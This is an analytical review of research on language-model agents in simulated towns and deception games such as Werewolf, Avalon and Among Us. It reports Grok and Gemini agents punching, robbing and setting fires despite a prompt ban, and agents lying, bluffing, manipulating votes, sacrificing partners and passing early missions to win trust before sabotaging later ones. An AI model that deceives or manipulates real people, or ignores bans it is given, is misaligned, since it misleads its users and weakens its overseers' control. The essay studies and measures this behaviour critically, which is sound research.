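The prompts can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because the Claude agents received them too. Ten Claude agents had the same need for influence, list that included punching, and arson tool, and Anchor had the same instruction to use physical confrontations. In 15 days, none of them punched or robbed anyone, or burned anything.

Claude following the prompt more faithfully doesn't fully explain this. Emergence AI also told the agents to approach proposals critically and not to "simply vote 'for' everything", but the Claude agents voted for almost everything. They gave the ban on violence much more weight than the request for dissent. The Grok agents, by contrast, tended to act on the request for conflict despite the ban. Capital letters didn't guarantee obedience either, since the GPT-5-mini agents had the same warning about running out of energy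 and died anyway.

Kade, the risk researcher, is instructed to take risks that others avoid, propose controversial laws and bet its resources, but its persona doesn't mention violence. Kade's offence rate was 3.6% on Grok and 0.07% on Claude in the mixed town. At the Grok rate, the Claude version would have committed about 148 offences instead of three. The two versions had different neighbours, but peaceful neighbours can't explain the Claude version's low rate, because it lived alongside two prolific offenders, one of whom burned down its home.

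Anchor's behaviour is the hardest to explain by persona. Its prompt explicitly told it to use physical confrontations, yet it committed only three offences in the mixed town and was less violent than Flora and Mira, who ran on the same model. Those two together committed 216 offences, and they set 53 fires without any instructions to burn things. Anchor was much less active, with roughly 500 actions judging by its offence rate of 0.6%, but at Flora's rate of 7.8%, even 500 actions would have produced about 39 offences.

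So the wording of a persona doesn't reliably predict which agents will offend, at least on Gemini. What happened to each agent early on may matter more. An agent drawn into a feud has many reasons in its memory to continue it, and it sees the tension in its relationship labels at every turn.

### What the prompt explains and what the model explains

The prompt made these particular crimes available and is the reason an agent might consider them reasonable moves. Much of the agents' language, such as Anchor's war on complacency, also comes from the prompt. What an agent does when its instructions conflict depends largely on the model. Claude nearly always treated "criminal" as a reason not to do something, while Grok and Gemini often treated it as a detail about the setting, as a player might in a video game that allows robbery.

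How much crime the prompt caused is still unknown, because Emergence AI used the same prompt in every town. Akkil and colleagues argue that a high crime count under identical rules reflects the model "rather than" the environment. This argument is sound for the differences between the single-model towns, as long as those differences hold up across runs, but not for the total in any one town. The published results would look the same if, for example, the line about punching caused half the violence in the Grok town and had no effect on Claude.

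A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Emergence AI could rerun the Grok and Gemini towns several times, keeping the crime tools but removing "punch" and "intimidate" from the influence passage, putting a plain ban in the arson description, and replacing Anchor's actual persona with its public description. If the agents still fought as much, the case against the models would be far stronger. I would guess that punching would drop a lot, particularly by Anchor on Grok, and that arson would drop less, since it spread in the mixed town without being requested in any persona.

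## Werewolf: bluffing, accusation and persuasion

Werewolf's rules require some agents to deceive, because a werewolf that is honest about its role loses. In Emergence World, by contrast, readers had to go to an appendix to learn what the company had asked its agents to do. The open questions in Werewolf are which lies agents choose, when they speak, whom they persuade, and whether they will give up a partner to save themselves.

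### Trust, confrontation, camouflage and leadership

In an early attempt at Tsinghua University, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had seven copies of gpt-3.5-turbo play against one another (*Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*). Each game had two werewolves, two villagers, a seer, a guard (another name for the doctor) and a witch, who has one potion to save a player and one to poison a player. The researchers did not train the model, so anything an agent learned had to fit into its prompt.

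Before each reply, the harness collected the rules, the agent's role, the last 15 messages and some older ones that a simple scoring rule had marked as important. The model picked five questions from a list written for its role, added two of its own, answered all seven and condensed the answers into a reflection. It then reasoned step by step and spoke.

The agents also drew on past games. The researchers stored every reply with a score of 1,000 − *T* for winners and *T* for losers, where *T* is the length of the game in days, so quicker wins and slower defeats scored higher. When a similar situation came up later, the model compared the lowest-scoring stored reply with some middle-scoring ones and turned the difference into advice. The advice had little substance; one example was to "vote to kill someone based on your observation and analysis". Only the village side received it. That side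 won more often in most conditions, but its win rate showed no clear trend as the store grew from 10 games to 40.

Xu and colleagues named four behaviours that they saw in the transcripts:

- Trust meant treating another player as an ally for a reason. Believing someone's accusation and voting on it counted, but a bare "I agree" did not. The researchers marked who trusted whom on a seven-by-seven grid and found more trust as the game went on, though they show only two games.
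- Confrontation meant acting against the other side. A werewolf called for Player 5's elimination, others declined to go along, and that night the guard protected Player 5 from the same werewolf.
- Camouflage meant hiding one's role or misleading others. One werewolf introduced itself as a villager. A seer who knew that Player 1 was a werewolf gave a made-up reason for the suspicion, and so passed on the warning without revealing its own role.
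- Leadership meant steering the group. A werewolf seconded another player's false accusation and called for a vote "to protect the villagers".

They describe these behaviours as not preprogrammed and say they left tips about them out of the prompt. But the published prompt includes advice not to reveal one's role casually "unless you're cheating other players". The question lists contain stronger hints, since werewolves could ask themselves which player might be the seer "most threatening to us", and villagers could ask whether to trust a self-declared seer. Attacking and protecting at night are moves in the game. The seer's made-up reason and the werewolf's opportunistic support for someone else's mistake are better examples of methods the agents chose themselves.

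To test whether the behaviours came from training data, the researchers renamed the roles, for instance from "werewolf" to "pretty girl", and saw similar play. This rules out a simple reaction to the word "werewolf", but the model may still have been recalling its training data, since a model that has read about Werewolf could recognise the game from its rules.

### A bias that good reasoning did not fix

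*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), from a different Tsinghua team, found that some apparent choices in Werewolf were just habits. Its first author is Zelai Xu, not the Yuzhuang Xu of the 2023 study. The paper starts with 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, in which GPT-4 correctly reasoned every time that it should choose at random but still favoured rock.

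In Werewolf, agents playing werewolves tended to attack Player 0 on the first night, when they knew nothing about the other players. Doctors in this version could protect themselves, and anyone else might have been a werewolf, but they protected someone else 38% of the time. When two players claimed to be the seer, villagers abstained 69% of the time, which left the decision to the werewolves.

The researchers corrected this without changing the language model. The model sorted statements into likely truths and likely deceptions and proposed several different actions, and a small separate network picked one. They trained that network by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to wins more probable. It played against its own earlier versions and against language-model agents with fixed styles of play. After this training, first-night attacks were almost evenly spread, doctors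 protected themselves 94% of the time, and villagers abstained far less.

Having more actions to choose from didn't help by itself. When the language model made the final choice from the same kind of list, its win rate as a villager fell from 30% to 23%, about the same as that of an agent that proposed only one action. The full agents did about as well as human players.

A werewolf agent that repeatedly targets the same player may tend to pick the first name on a list, so the pattern alone does not show emergent strategy or a grudge.

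### Bidding for the right to speak

Most simulations fix the speaking order, which removes an important social decision. At Google, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024), in *Werewolf Arena*, made agents compete to speak. They shuffled the names in each list to reduce the bias towards the first or last option. Each day's debate among the eight players had up to eight turns, and each turn worked like this:

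1. Every living player bids from 0 to 4. A bid of 0 means "I would like to observe", 1 means general thoughts, 2 something critical and specific, 3 an urgent need to speak, and 4 that someone has addressed the player directly.
2. The highest bidder speaks.
3. If several players tie, the harness draws one at random, with better odds for anyone the last speaker mentioned.
4. The message joins the debate, and everyone bids again.

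Most players bid 0 at the start of a debate and joined in later. About 40% of those whom the last speaker had mentioned bid 4, which Bailis and colleagues interpret as a strong desire to respond. But the scale defines 4 as the bid for a player who has to answer, so these players were largely following instructions. One game gives better evidence of strategy. After the seer exposed a werewolf called Ginger, her partner Jackson also bid 4, to defend her, while the rest of the village bid 0 or 2.

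The researchers collected mock votes after every message to see who swayed whom. In one debate, the seer's accusation against a werewolf called Derek split the village. Derek invented a role for himself and accused someone else, which turned an undecided villager against him. The doctor kept suspecting the seer until another player backed her up. On average, a majority formed between the second and fifth messages, so speaking early could matter a great deal.

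The tournament covered six Gemini and GPT models, with ten games per pairing. In the final, Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than GPT-4, especially as the village. GPT-4's werewolves took 3.13 turns per debate and Gemini's took 1.75, and the Gemini villagers seem to have found GPT-4's long, formal, indirect messages suspicious. Bailis and colleagues add that GPT-4 also spoke more as the village, with 6.25 turns to Gemini's 4.86, but this follows from the werewolf figures, because each debate has eight turns and the villagers take the ones the werewolves don't.

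A seer who identifies a werewolf still has to convince the village. When GPT-4o seers exposed a werewolf, the village believed them 91% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5 and never for Gemini Flash. These percentages come from few games, but simulations show how much being believed matters. The village won only 1.2% of games when players exchanged no information, and the researchers report that it won 100% when everyone believed the seer. The 100% figure can't be right for the algorithm they published, in which the werewolves kill the seer on the first night in about one game in seven (1/6 × 7/8), but the gap between the two win rates would still be large.

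### Foaster's 2025 round-robin

Foaster, a company that develops AI agents, built on this design in 2025 with a smaller game of two werewolves, a seer, a witch and two villagers. The players first elect a mayor, who breaks ties. Each of seven models played ten games against every other, 210 in all, and received separate Elo ratings as werewolves and as villagers. Foaster measured a model's manipulation by how often the village voted out one of its own when that model played the werewolves.

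| Model | Elo as werewolf | Elo as villager | Village voted out its own, day 1 | Same, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 | 93% | 93% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1168 | 1091 | 53% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 | 60% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1107 | 1239 | 41% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 | 1273 | 50% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1077 | 1274 | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | 1030 | 14% | 0% |

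Foaster doesn't give a baseline for these percentages. On the first day, four of the six players belong to the village, or three of five if someone died overnight, so a village voting at random would eliminate one of its own 60–67% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro only just reached that level, and five models fell below it, which means that on balance their opponents identified them better than chance. GPT-5 is the only model that clearly manipulated the village by this measure, though it faced slightly easier opponents because it never played against itself.

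Foaster measured resistance to manipulation by how often a village eliminated its own seer or witch, and by how often it caught a werewolf on the first day. Kimi-K2's villagers caught a werewolf on the first day in 27.5% of games, and a later version's villagers did so in 45%. Chance would give 33–40%, so the first version did worse than chance and the later one did a little better.

As a werewolf, GPT-5 usually ran for mayor promising orderly procedure, with equal speaking turns, reasons for every vote and a tie-break rule announced in advance. It then used the procedure against the village. In one game, a seer called Liam was playing cautiously to stay alive, and the GPT-5 werewolves had him voted out for not committing himself. In another, a mayor called Diana banned further role claims, limited the vote to two players and announced that she would break any tie against Charlie, who was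 innocent. In her private reasoning, she planned to spare the self-declared seer that day and kill him on the second night.

Foaster calls this social engineering, and some of it plainly was. But GPT-5 played much the same way when it was a villager. One innocent GPT-5 mayor also demanded exact quotations and announced her tie-break rule in advance. Part of the werewolves' success may therefore have come from the model's ordinary style, which sounded trustworthy in either role.

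### A newer ranking, and rules that make lying pay

GPT-5 no longer leads. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and far larger comparison, run by Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, with 31,472 games among eight models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5 mini last. The researchers chose from the leading models as of February 2026, so this ranking is a snapshot too.

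The rating method scores each model's contribution separately for each role, which shows weaknesses that an overall win rate would hide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, hurt their own side when they played the seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect the models had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion.

The test games played before the tournament are more important for the study of deception. In 500 games under standard rules, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview in all eight seats, the village won 73%. The seer could reveal its role at once and the doctor could protect it every night, so there was little the werewolves could do. The designers then barred doctors from protecting themselves or the same player twice in a row, ruled that a tied vote eliminates no one, and rotated the speaking and voting order. The village's win rate fell to 57%.

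Under the standard rules, telling the truth was a very strong strategy for the seer, and the designers changed the rules partly to make persuasion and bluffing matter. The amount of bluffing a Werewolf study finds depends on design choices like these as well as on the models.

### How one false claim changes a vote

Suppose six players are alive: Sara the seer, Dan the doctor, the villagers Nora and Omar, and the werewolves Walt and Wanda. Sara checked Walt during the night and announces that he is a werewolf. She votes against Walt, and both werewolves vote against her, so Dan, Nora and Omar decide the outcome. Walt leaves only if all three believe Sara. If two do, the vote is tied at three each and nobody leaves. If fewer than two do, Sara leaves.

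Suppose that if Walt simply denies the charge, each of the three believes Sara with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If he instead claims to be the real seer and says he checked Sara and found she is a werewolf, that probability drops to 0.5.

| Walt's reply | Walt leaves | Tie | Sara leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| False seer claim | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

The lie doesn't have to convince anyone fully. It only has to make two honest players unsure.

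To resist the bluff, the village would first have to notice that one of the two claimants is almost certainly a werewolf. Before anyone spoke, Nora had a 40% chance of being right if she accused any of the other five players. Now the chance is 50% for each claimant and 33% for each of the other three. Abstaining or voting for one of the other three is therefore a mistake, which Zelai Xu's untrained villagers usually made.

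The village would also have to notice that the two stories are not equally likely. If Sara is honest, she checked Walt and spoke up, and he lied in reply. If Walt is honest, he checked Sara, who is a werewolf, and she opened with a false seer claim that happened to accuse the real seer out of four possible targets. If seers who find a werewolf speak up 80% of the time and exposed werewolves counterclaim half the time, the probability for Sara's story is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If werewolves open with a false seer claim 20% of the time and the real seer always answers, the probability for Walt's is 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05. The chance that the seer had checked the other claimant is the same in both stories and cancels out. The odds are then 8 to 1 in Sara's favour, so a village that works this out should remove Walt by four votes to two.

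Many models probably wouldn't work it out. Yang, Wu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, 2026) tested 40 configurations of openly available models on 1,224 messages that cast suspicion on someone. Each model took the place of a village player and rated the accuser and the target from −3 (village) to +3 (werewolf), then reported how far the message had moved each rating. If the model already trusted the accuser, its rating of the target rose by 0.94 when the accuser was honest and 0.96 when the accuser was a werewolf. The model also came to see the accuser as more innocent. Walt's claim would therefore be most dangerous if the others had trusted him before Sara spoke.

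When the larger models already suspected a werewolf, its accusation backfired, making them slightly less suspicious of the target (−0.12) and more suspicious of the accuser (+0.47). Yang and colleagues didn't test rival role claims or any closed frontier models, so these results are only a rough guide to how Walt would fare.

Foaster recorded a game in which a seer played by GPT-OSS exposed Bob, a werewolf played by Grok 4. Bob replied that he was the seer and she was the werewolf. His partner backed him, and the one remaining villager voted with them. Foaster describes this as turning a certain loss into an even chance, but only four players seem to have been left, two of them werewolves, so Bob's side already had half the votes.

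A seer can also avoid competing role claims by accusing a werewolf without revealing her own role. In another of Foaster's games, a seer called Eve knew that Nina was a werewolf but argued only from Nina's suspicious support in the mayoral election. After each message, the harness recorded how willing the villagers were to eliminate Nina. Willingness rose most when a villager called Bob publicly committed his vote, with Hugo's rising from 73% to 85% and Liam's from 70% to 80%. This is one game, but it suggests that a firm commitment from a second player can persuade more than the original accusation.

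### Is sacrificing a partner part of the role?

Agents playing werewolves are instructed to hide their identity and kill at night, but they choose which lies to tell. In one of Foaster's games, a Kimi-K2 werewolf called Hugo let slip whom the werewolves had attacked, which only they and the witch could know. He then claimed to be the witch. The bluff depended on a guess, stated in his private reasoning, that the real witch might stay silent to avoid exposure. She later used her poison to end the bluff.

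Several models sacrificed a partner, which seems a more surprising choice because the werewolves are a team. When the village turned on a Gemini 2.5 Flash werewolf called Oscar, his partner Grace voted against him, reasoning that her vote couldn't save him and that joining the majority would protect her cover. A Qwen3 werewolf led the attack on its partner as soon as the partner slipped up.

Foaster's write-up doesn't include the prompts, so readers can't tell whether anything in them suggested the sacrifice. In Game Arena, the agents' instructions put the team's victory ahead of individual survival, which is fairly close to an instruction to sacrifice a player whenever that helps the team. The agents may have used the tactic without being asked to, but they knew it from human play and didn't invent it. A witch played by Grok 4 recognised it in an opponent and called it "bussing", the usual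 slang among players.

A werewolf that votes against a doomed partner may just be following the majority rather than acting strategically, and its stated reasons could be a justification for going along. Leading the attack early, as the Qwen3 werewolf did, is better evidence of a plan. It also isn't clear that sacrificing a partner works. Foaster describes the later version of Kimi-K2 as consistently sacrificing its partner and the earlier one as preferring bold bluffs, yet their werewolf ratings were almost identical, at 1172 and 1168.

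How the werewolves behaved in mayoral elections is closer to emergent behaviour in the strict sense. Weaker pairs often both ran for mayor, which split their support. In a stronger pair, Frank ran first, and Katia then stayed out because a second candidate could cost them votes and attract suspicion. Both had instructions to win, and either could run. The division of labour came from Katia's response to Frank's candidacy.

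## Avalon: trust and reputation over repeated games

In Avalon, every mission leaves a public record of who took part and how many of them played "fail". Evil players can do damage only if the others let them onto missions, so they need trust more than werewolves, who kill at night whether or not anyone believes them. Human groups tend to play many games together and remember who fooled them last time. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, recreated this by having the same five agents play 50 games in a row while keeping notes on one another.

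### Avalon agents in 2023

Three years earlier, GPT-3.5 played Avalon worse than a simple rule-based bot. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five-player games against bots that ignored everything the other players said. The bot for an ordinary good player listed every possible pair of evil players, crossed out those that a failed mission had ruled out, and approved only the teams least likely to include an evil player. The good side won 38.2% of games with this bot and 22.2% when GPT-3.5 took its place. Yet GPT-3.5 was slightly better at identifying who was evil (76.0% accuracy against 71.8%), so it seems to have had trouble turning its suspicions into votes.

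GPT-3.5 did better as the Assassin, winning 66.7% of games against the bot's 61.8%. It won all of them by identifying Merlin, and none by failing three missions. Light and colleagues suspect that players gave their roles away in discussion, where a language model also wrote the bots' lines. When GPT-3.5 played every role, evil players often revealed themselves too. One Assassin recommended a player on the good side for "dedication to the cause of Evil". The researchers say they had explicitly told evil players not to reveal themselves. But the prompt that assigned the roles also said "do not pretend to be other roles throughout the game". Evil players have to pretend to be good, so this instruction may have caused some of the confessions.

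*Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces recursive contemplation, a method meant to make agents harder to deceive. The agent first guesses everyone's role from its own point of view, then drafts a private thought and a public statement. Before speaking, it predicts how players in each role would interpret the statement and revises both drafts.

In six-player games against evil players that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the good side won 83.3% of games with recursive contemplation and 15.0% with ordinary reasoning. Some of the gain came from a stronger model, because GPT-4 did the revising, and the good side won 40.0% with ordinary reasoning on GPT-4 alone. Recursive contemplation helped the good side mainly against opponents that didn't use it. When the evil side used it too, the good side's win rate fell to 19.4%.

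Lan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, looked for social behaviours like those Yuzhuang Xu's team had described in Werewolf. They measured leadership by how many players approved a leader's team, and persuasion by how often players put themselves forward for a mission and got on it. To measure confrontation, they had ChatGPT judge whether a player's reply expressed distrust of another player. Leaders on the good side averaged over 80% approval, and Merlin often confronted the evil players.

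Morgana, one of the two evil roles, was explicitly instructed to assume a false identity, although Lan and colleagues were struck that evil agents sometimes did this without explicit instructions. Her prompt includes the sentence "You always pretend to be a loyal servant" and instructions to recommend herself for missions and let them fail. It is more surprising that she claimed a false identity in the first round only 10% of the time.

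These agents also learned between games by writing strategy tips for each role. Lan and colleagues had them leave out players' names, so an agent could learn how Morgana tends to play but not that it should be careful with a player named Bob.

### What the agents remembered

In Ellawela's experiment, the notes were about named players. All agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and they played 188 games in total:

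| Games | Players per game | Memory across games | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5–10 | Yes | Low |
| 60 | 5–10 | No | Low |
| 18 | 5 | Yes | Low, medium and high (6 games each) |

The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Decisions took an average of 7.5 seconds at low effort, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high.

After each game with memory, the harness revealed everyone's role. Each agent then wrote two or three sentences about its own play and a brief observation about every other player. In the next game, it received its last three self-assessments and all its observations. Agents kept the same names across games, but the harness assigned roles at random each time.

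An agent's notes could therefore include that Bob was evil last time, which is no evidence of whether he is evil now. Notes on Bob's style would be more useful if he talked differently when he was evil. But all five agents used the same model and prompts, so any lasting difference between them had to come from their memories, names or luck.

### How reputations formed

Ellawela counted 15 descriptive words in the notes from the 50-game tournament, and separately counted positive words up to game 20.

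| Player | Most common descriptions, 50 games | Positive words by game 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | straightforward (29), cautious (25), trustworthy (21) | 76 |
| Diana | subtle (35), straightforward (25), quiet (16) | 63 |
| Charlie | subtle (38), straightforward (25), cautious (23) | 49 |
| Bob | subtle (28), straightforward (27), cautious (26) | 42 |
| Eve | cautious (26), subtle (25), quiet (25) | 29 |

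Charlie's reputation as "subtle" seems less consistent than Ellawela claims. The other agents wrote 200 observations about each player. Those about Charlie mentioned "subtle" 38 times, so fewer than one in five used the word, and those about Diana mentioned it nearly as often. Alice stands out more clearly, with only nine mentions of "subtle" and by far the most praise.

The agents used their notes in discussion. In game 3, Bob suggested starting with Alice and Diana because both "tend to play pretty straightforwardly early". A keyword search found 105 such references to past behaviour. With five players and at least three missions per game, the fifty games must have contained at least 750 messages, so at most about one in seven mentioned the past.

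Descriptions also depended heavily on the role a player had just had:

| Player | "Straightforward" when good | "Straightforward" when evil | "Subtle" when good | "Subtle" when evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 28 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Bob | 27 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Eve | 16 | 1 | 9 | 16 |

Players are good in three games out of five on average, so if roles made no difference, about 60% of the mentions of each word would come from games in which the player was good. For "straightforward", 71 of the 73 mentions do. Mentions of "subtle" come disproportionately from games in which the player was evil for Bob and Eve, but not for Alice. Ellawela doesn't give this breakdown for Charlie and Diana, the two players whom the others most often called subtle.

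The agents wrote all these notes after learning everyone's role, so hindsight alone could explain the difference. An agent that has just learned that Bob was evil is unlikely to call him straightforward, even if he behaved exactly as he had in the previous game. Ellawela acknowledges that the descriptions are retrospective, but still thinks they suggest that agents learn to recognise how good and evil players behave. Testing that would require the agents to write their observations before the harness reveals the roles.

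### Who got onto missions

Ellawela then compared the two players with the best reputations at game 20, Alice and Diana, with the two with the worst, Bob and Eve. Over the next 30 games, Alice and Diana had 150 places on approved missions, 46% more than Bob and Eve, who had 103. The difference was still 38% after Ellawela excluded cases in which leaders picked themselves.

This fits the idea that reputation affects who gets chosen, but it comes from one tournament and compares only two players with two others. Alice and Diana may have been on the good side more often in those 30 games, which would have given Merlin more reason to support them. The order of names could also matter. Zelai Xu's team found that Werewolf agents tended to attack Player 0, and Alice may have come first in the list from which leaders chose. But order can't easily explain why Diana had a better reputation than Bob.

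Ellawela could check whether leaders also favoured Alice and Diana in the five-player games without memory. A stronger test would be to swap the notes about Alice and Eve after game 20 and see whether the invitations depend on the notes or the names.

Other experiments have varied memory more precisely than Ellawela, who compared only full memory with none. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, researchers could give agents a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been, whether or not the agents were allowed to lie. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see, from 0 to 80, in four games that test cooperation, and found that longer recall weakened the intention to cooperate.

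Memory may have helped the good side in that comparison. The evil side won 40 of the 60 games with memory and 48 of the 60 without it, though the difference could be chance. Some of the agents' remarks suggest how memory might help. One said it was wary of "repeating last game's mistake of over-trusting early success". In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player was evil this time, and he was right because the roles were random. Ellawela sees this as part of a progression in which agents discover reputation, learn to distrust it and then distrust it routinely. But both quotes offered for the progression come from game 35, so they can't show a change over time.

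### Passing early missions to gain trust

Evil players can play "success" on early missions to gain trust and then sabotage later ones, which human players call the "sleeper agent" tactic. Evil players passed early missions in none of the six low-effort games, five of the six medium-effort games and four of the six high-effort games (75% of the medium- and high-effort games combined).

Ellawela reports that the tactic appeared in 36% (27 of 76) of the other five-player games at low effort. The other datasets contain only 70 such games, so the 76 probably include the six low-effort games above. Even so, 36% is a better baseline than zero. If it is the true rate, six games in a row without the tactic would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

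The gap between 36% and 75% is probably not just luck, but 12 games is a small sample, and the games weren't independent. The agents kept their memories between games, so once one of them had used the tactic, the others could write it down and copy it. An evil player also has to get onto an early mission before it can pass one, and Ellawela doesn't report how often that happened at each effort level. Going from medium to high effort didn't increase use of the tactic.

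The paper gives some detail about one game, the third at medium effort. Eve, an evil player, passed missions 1 and 3 and sabotaged a later one. Missions in five-player games have 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3 players, so Eve held back on the two smallest, where a "fail" card would have immediately exposed her to a good partner. The good side can't have won all of the first three missions, because the game would have ended before Eve's sabotage. The other evil player must therefore have failed one of them, drawing suspicion while Eve gained trust.

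The paper doesn't give the other players' roles, so the rest of this example is invented. Suppose Alice is Merlin, Bob and Charlie are ordinary good players, and Diana is evil, like Eve.

| Mission | Team | "Fail" cards | What Bob can deduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob, Eve | 0 | Nothing for certain |
| 2 | Bob, Charlie, Diana | 1, from Diana | At least one of Charlie and Diana is evil |
| 3 | Bob, Eve | 0 | Nothing more for certain |
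| 4 | Alice, Bob, Eve | 1, from Eve | One of Alice and Eve is evil, and one of Charlie and Diana |

The score is now two all, and Bob leads the last mission. He needs two good teammates, so he has to choose between Alice and Eve, and between Charlie and Diana. Logically, Alice and Eve are equally suspect. But Bob has been on two successful missions with Eve and none with Alice, so he is likely to pick Eve, who then sabotages the mission and wins the game. If she had played "fail" on mission 1, he would have known she was evil from the start. The bots in AvalonBench would be vulnerable to the same trick, because they break ties in favour of teams that overlap with the last successful one.

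How much Bob should trust Eve after mission 1 depends on how common the tactic is. Before the mission, the chance that she is evil is 50%, because two of the other four players are. If evil players pass a first mission with probability *p*, then after a success

chance that Eve is evil = *p* / (1 + *p*)

If evil players always sabotage, a success proves that Eve is good. If *p* is 36%, the chance that she is evil falls to 26%. If *p* is 75%, it falls only to 43%, and if evil players always pass, Bob learns nothing from the success. Ellawela's percentages count games rather than single missions, so they only stand in for *p* here, but they illustrate that the tactic works best when the other players don't expect it.

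The tactic is also risky. After Eve had let two missions succeed, the evil side had to make the other three fail or identify Merlin at the end. Ellawela doesn't report whether evil players who passed early missions won more often, so it is unknown whether the tactic helped these agents win.

### What the prompts and human guides supplied

Ellawela writes that reputations "emerge organically" when agents have memory. The prompt after each game told every agent to write notes describing all the other players, and the harness fed these notes back. The prompt for discussion also asked for "a strategic comment about who to trust", which came close to telling agents to mention the notes. If the preference for Alice and Diana came from the notes, it is a good example of emergent behaviour, because it formed across several agents and no prompt told them to prefer particular players for missions.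 Bob warned against relying on past games without being asked to, but this was one agent's remark rather than a group pattern.

Evil players had orders to sabotage missions and to deceive "while appearing trustworthy". On a mission, they were offered both cards and told to choose "strategically", which hints that "success" might sometimes be the better choice. No prompt suggested the sleeper tactic of passing early missions and sabotaging later ones, so that plan was unrequested, though a single agent can carry it out. The way Eve and her partner split the work would be closer to emergent behaviour, especially as the evil players had no private discussion until the missions were over. But this happened in only one game and could have been accidental.

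The 2023 studies gave evil players much less freedom. Wang and colleagues told them to fail missions by default, "even if it risks revealing your identity", and Lan and colleagues gave Morgana similar orders. If their agents seldom used the sleeper tactic, they may have been following these orders rather than lacking the ability.

The tactic could easily have come from GPT-5.1's training data. In 2023, Light and colleagues listed "Sleeper agent" among common human strategies and advised at least one evil player to use it. What's Eric Playing?'s *#8* (2015), a review of Avalon on a board-game blog, reminds evil players that playing "success" helps them look good, and says early successes therefore mean "almost nothing". The tactic is familiar enough that *AVCORP* (2026), a dataset for training lie detectors on Avalon games, mentions it in its summary of the rules.

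Programs can also learn to play Avalon well without human advice. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues trained a bot called DeepRole, which could neither speak nor read messages, purely by having it play against itself (*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, 2019). When DeepRole joined four people in online games, its side won 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.1% for a human in the same position. GPT-5.1 might likewise have worked out the sleeper tactic from the rules, or it might have remembered a tip and seen where it applied. More thinking time would help with both, so the effect of reasoning effort doesn't show which happened.

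A more informative test would change the rules so that the usual advice becomes bad. If the good side needed only two successful missions, an evil player who passed the first one would give it half of what it needed to win. An agent that still did so would probably be following remembered advice, while one that stopped would be taking the rules into account, wherever it had first learned the tactic.

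## Among Us: lies that can be checked against actions

A failed mission in Avalon shows that somebody on the team is evil, but the other players have to work out who. In a murder game, the software records who the killer is and who saw the killing. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) used such a record in an early text game inspired by Mafia and Among Us. Players search a locked house for a key while one of them kills the others. After each murder, the survivors each make a statement and then vote on whom to banish. In one game, Sally said she had seen Lena kill Bryce in the hallway, and Lena replied that she had been in the bathroom the whole time.

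When GPT-3 Curie played every role, players caught the killer in 33% of games without discussion and 55% with it. But discussion also lowered the accuracy of eyewitnesses' votes from 82% to 70%, so other agents evidently persuaded some eyewitnesses to vote against what they had seen. Eyewitnesses running on GPT-3.5 always voted correctly. More advanced models were better at escaping banishment in 18 of 24 comparisons, although GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures.

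### What the log can and cannot show

In Among Us, the software records every movement, task and killing, so researchers can identify false statements without judging how suspicious they sound. For example, an impostor might say it was fixing wires in Admin when the log shows it was in Electrical with the victim. In *AMONGAGENTS*, Chi, Mao and Tang (2024) built the text version of the game that later studies extended. They concluded that language models could follow the rules but needed better strategies for deception.

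As with the credit ledger in Emergence World, readers can't tell from the log alone whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) reports hallucinations in 26% of crewmates' statements at meetings, such as mentions of rooms they had never visited. A filter that rejected such statements cut the rate to 8%. Crewmates have little reason to lie about where they were, so their error rate is a useful baseline for how often impostors are simply mistaken. Counting every false statement by an impostor as a lie would overstate how often impostors lie.

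Checking statements against the log also fails to detect deception that uses only true statements. An impostor who changes the subject to something that really happened may be deceiving the others without lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso distinguish deception from lying in their measurements.

### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's sandbox has five crewmates, two impostors and a limit of 50 steps. At each step, an agent summarises its memory, writes a plan and picks an action from a list. The impostor's prompt includes the instruction to "craft your speech carefully" but no sample lies. The impostor can pretend to work by choosing "fake task" from the list, but it has to make up its own alibis. In one logged step, an impostor chose to travel through a vent to Security partly because one of its listed tasks was there and could serve as an alibi.

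The researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models and gave each model two Elo ratings, one as an impostor ("deception") and one as a crewmate ("detection"). All ratings started at 1500. If an impostor has rating *I* and the crewmates' average rating is *C*, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*C* − *I*) / 400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *E* is the impostor's expected chance of winning. An impostor rated 1600 against crewmates averaging 1500 has a 64% expected chance, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and drops about 20 if it loses.

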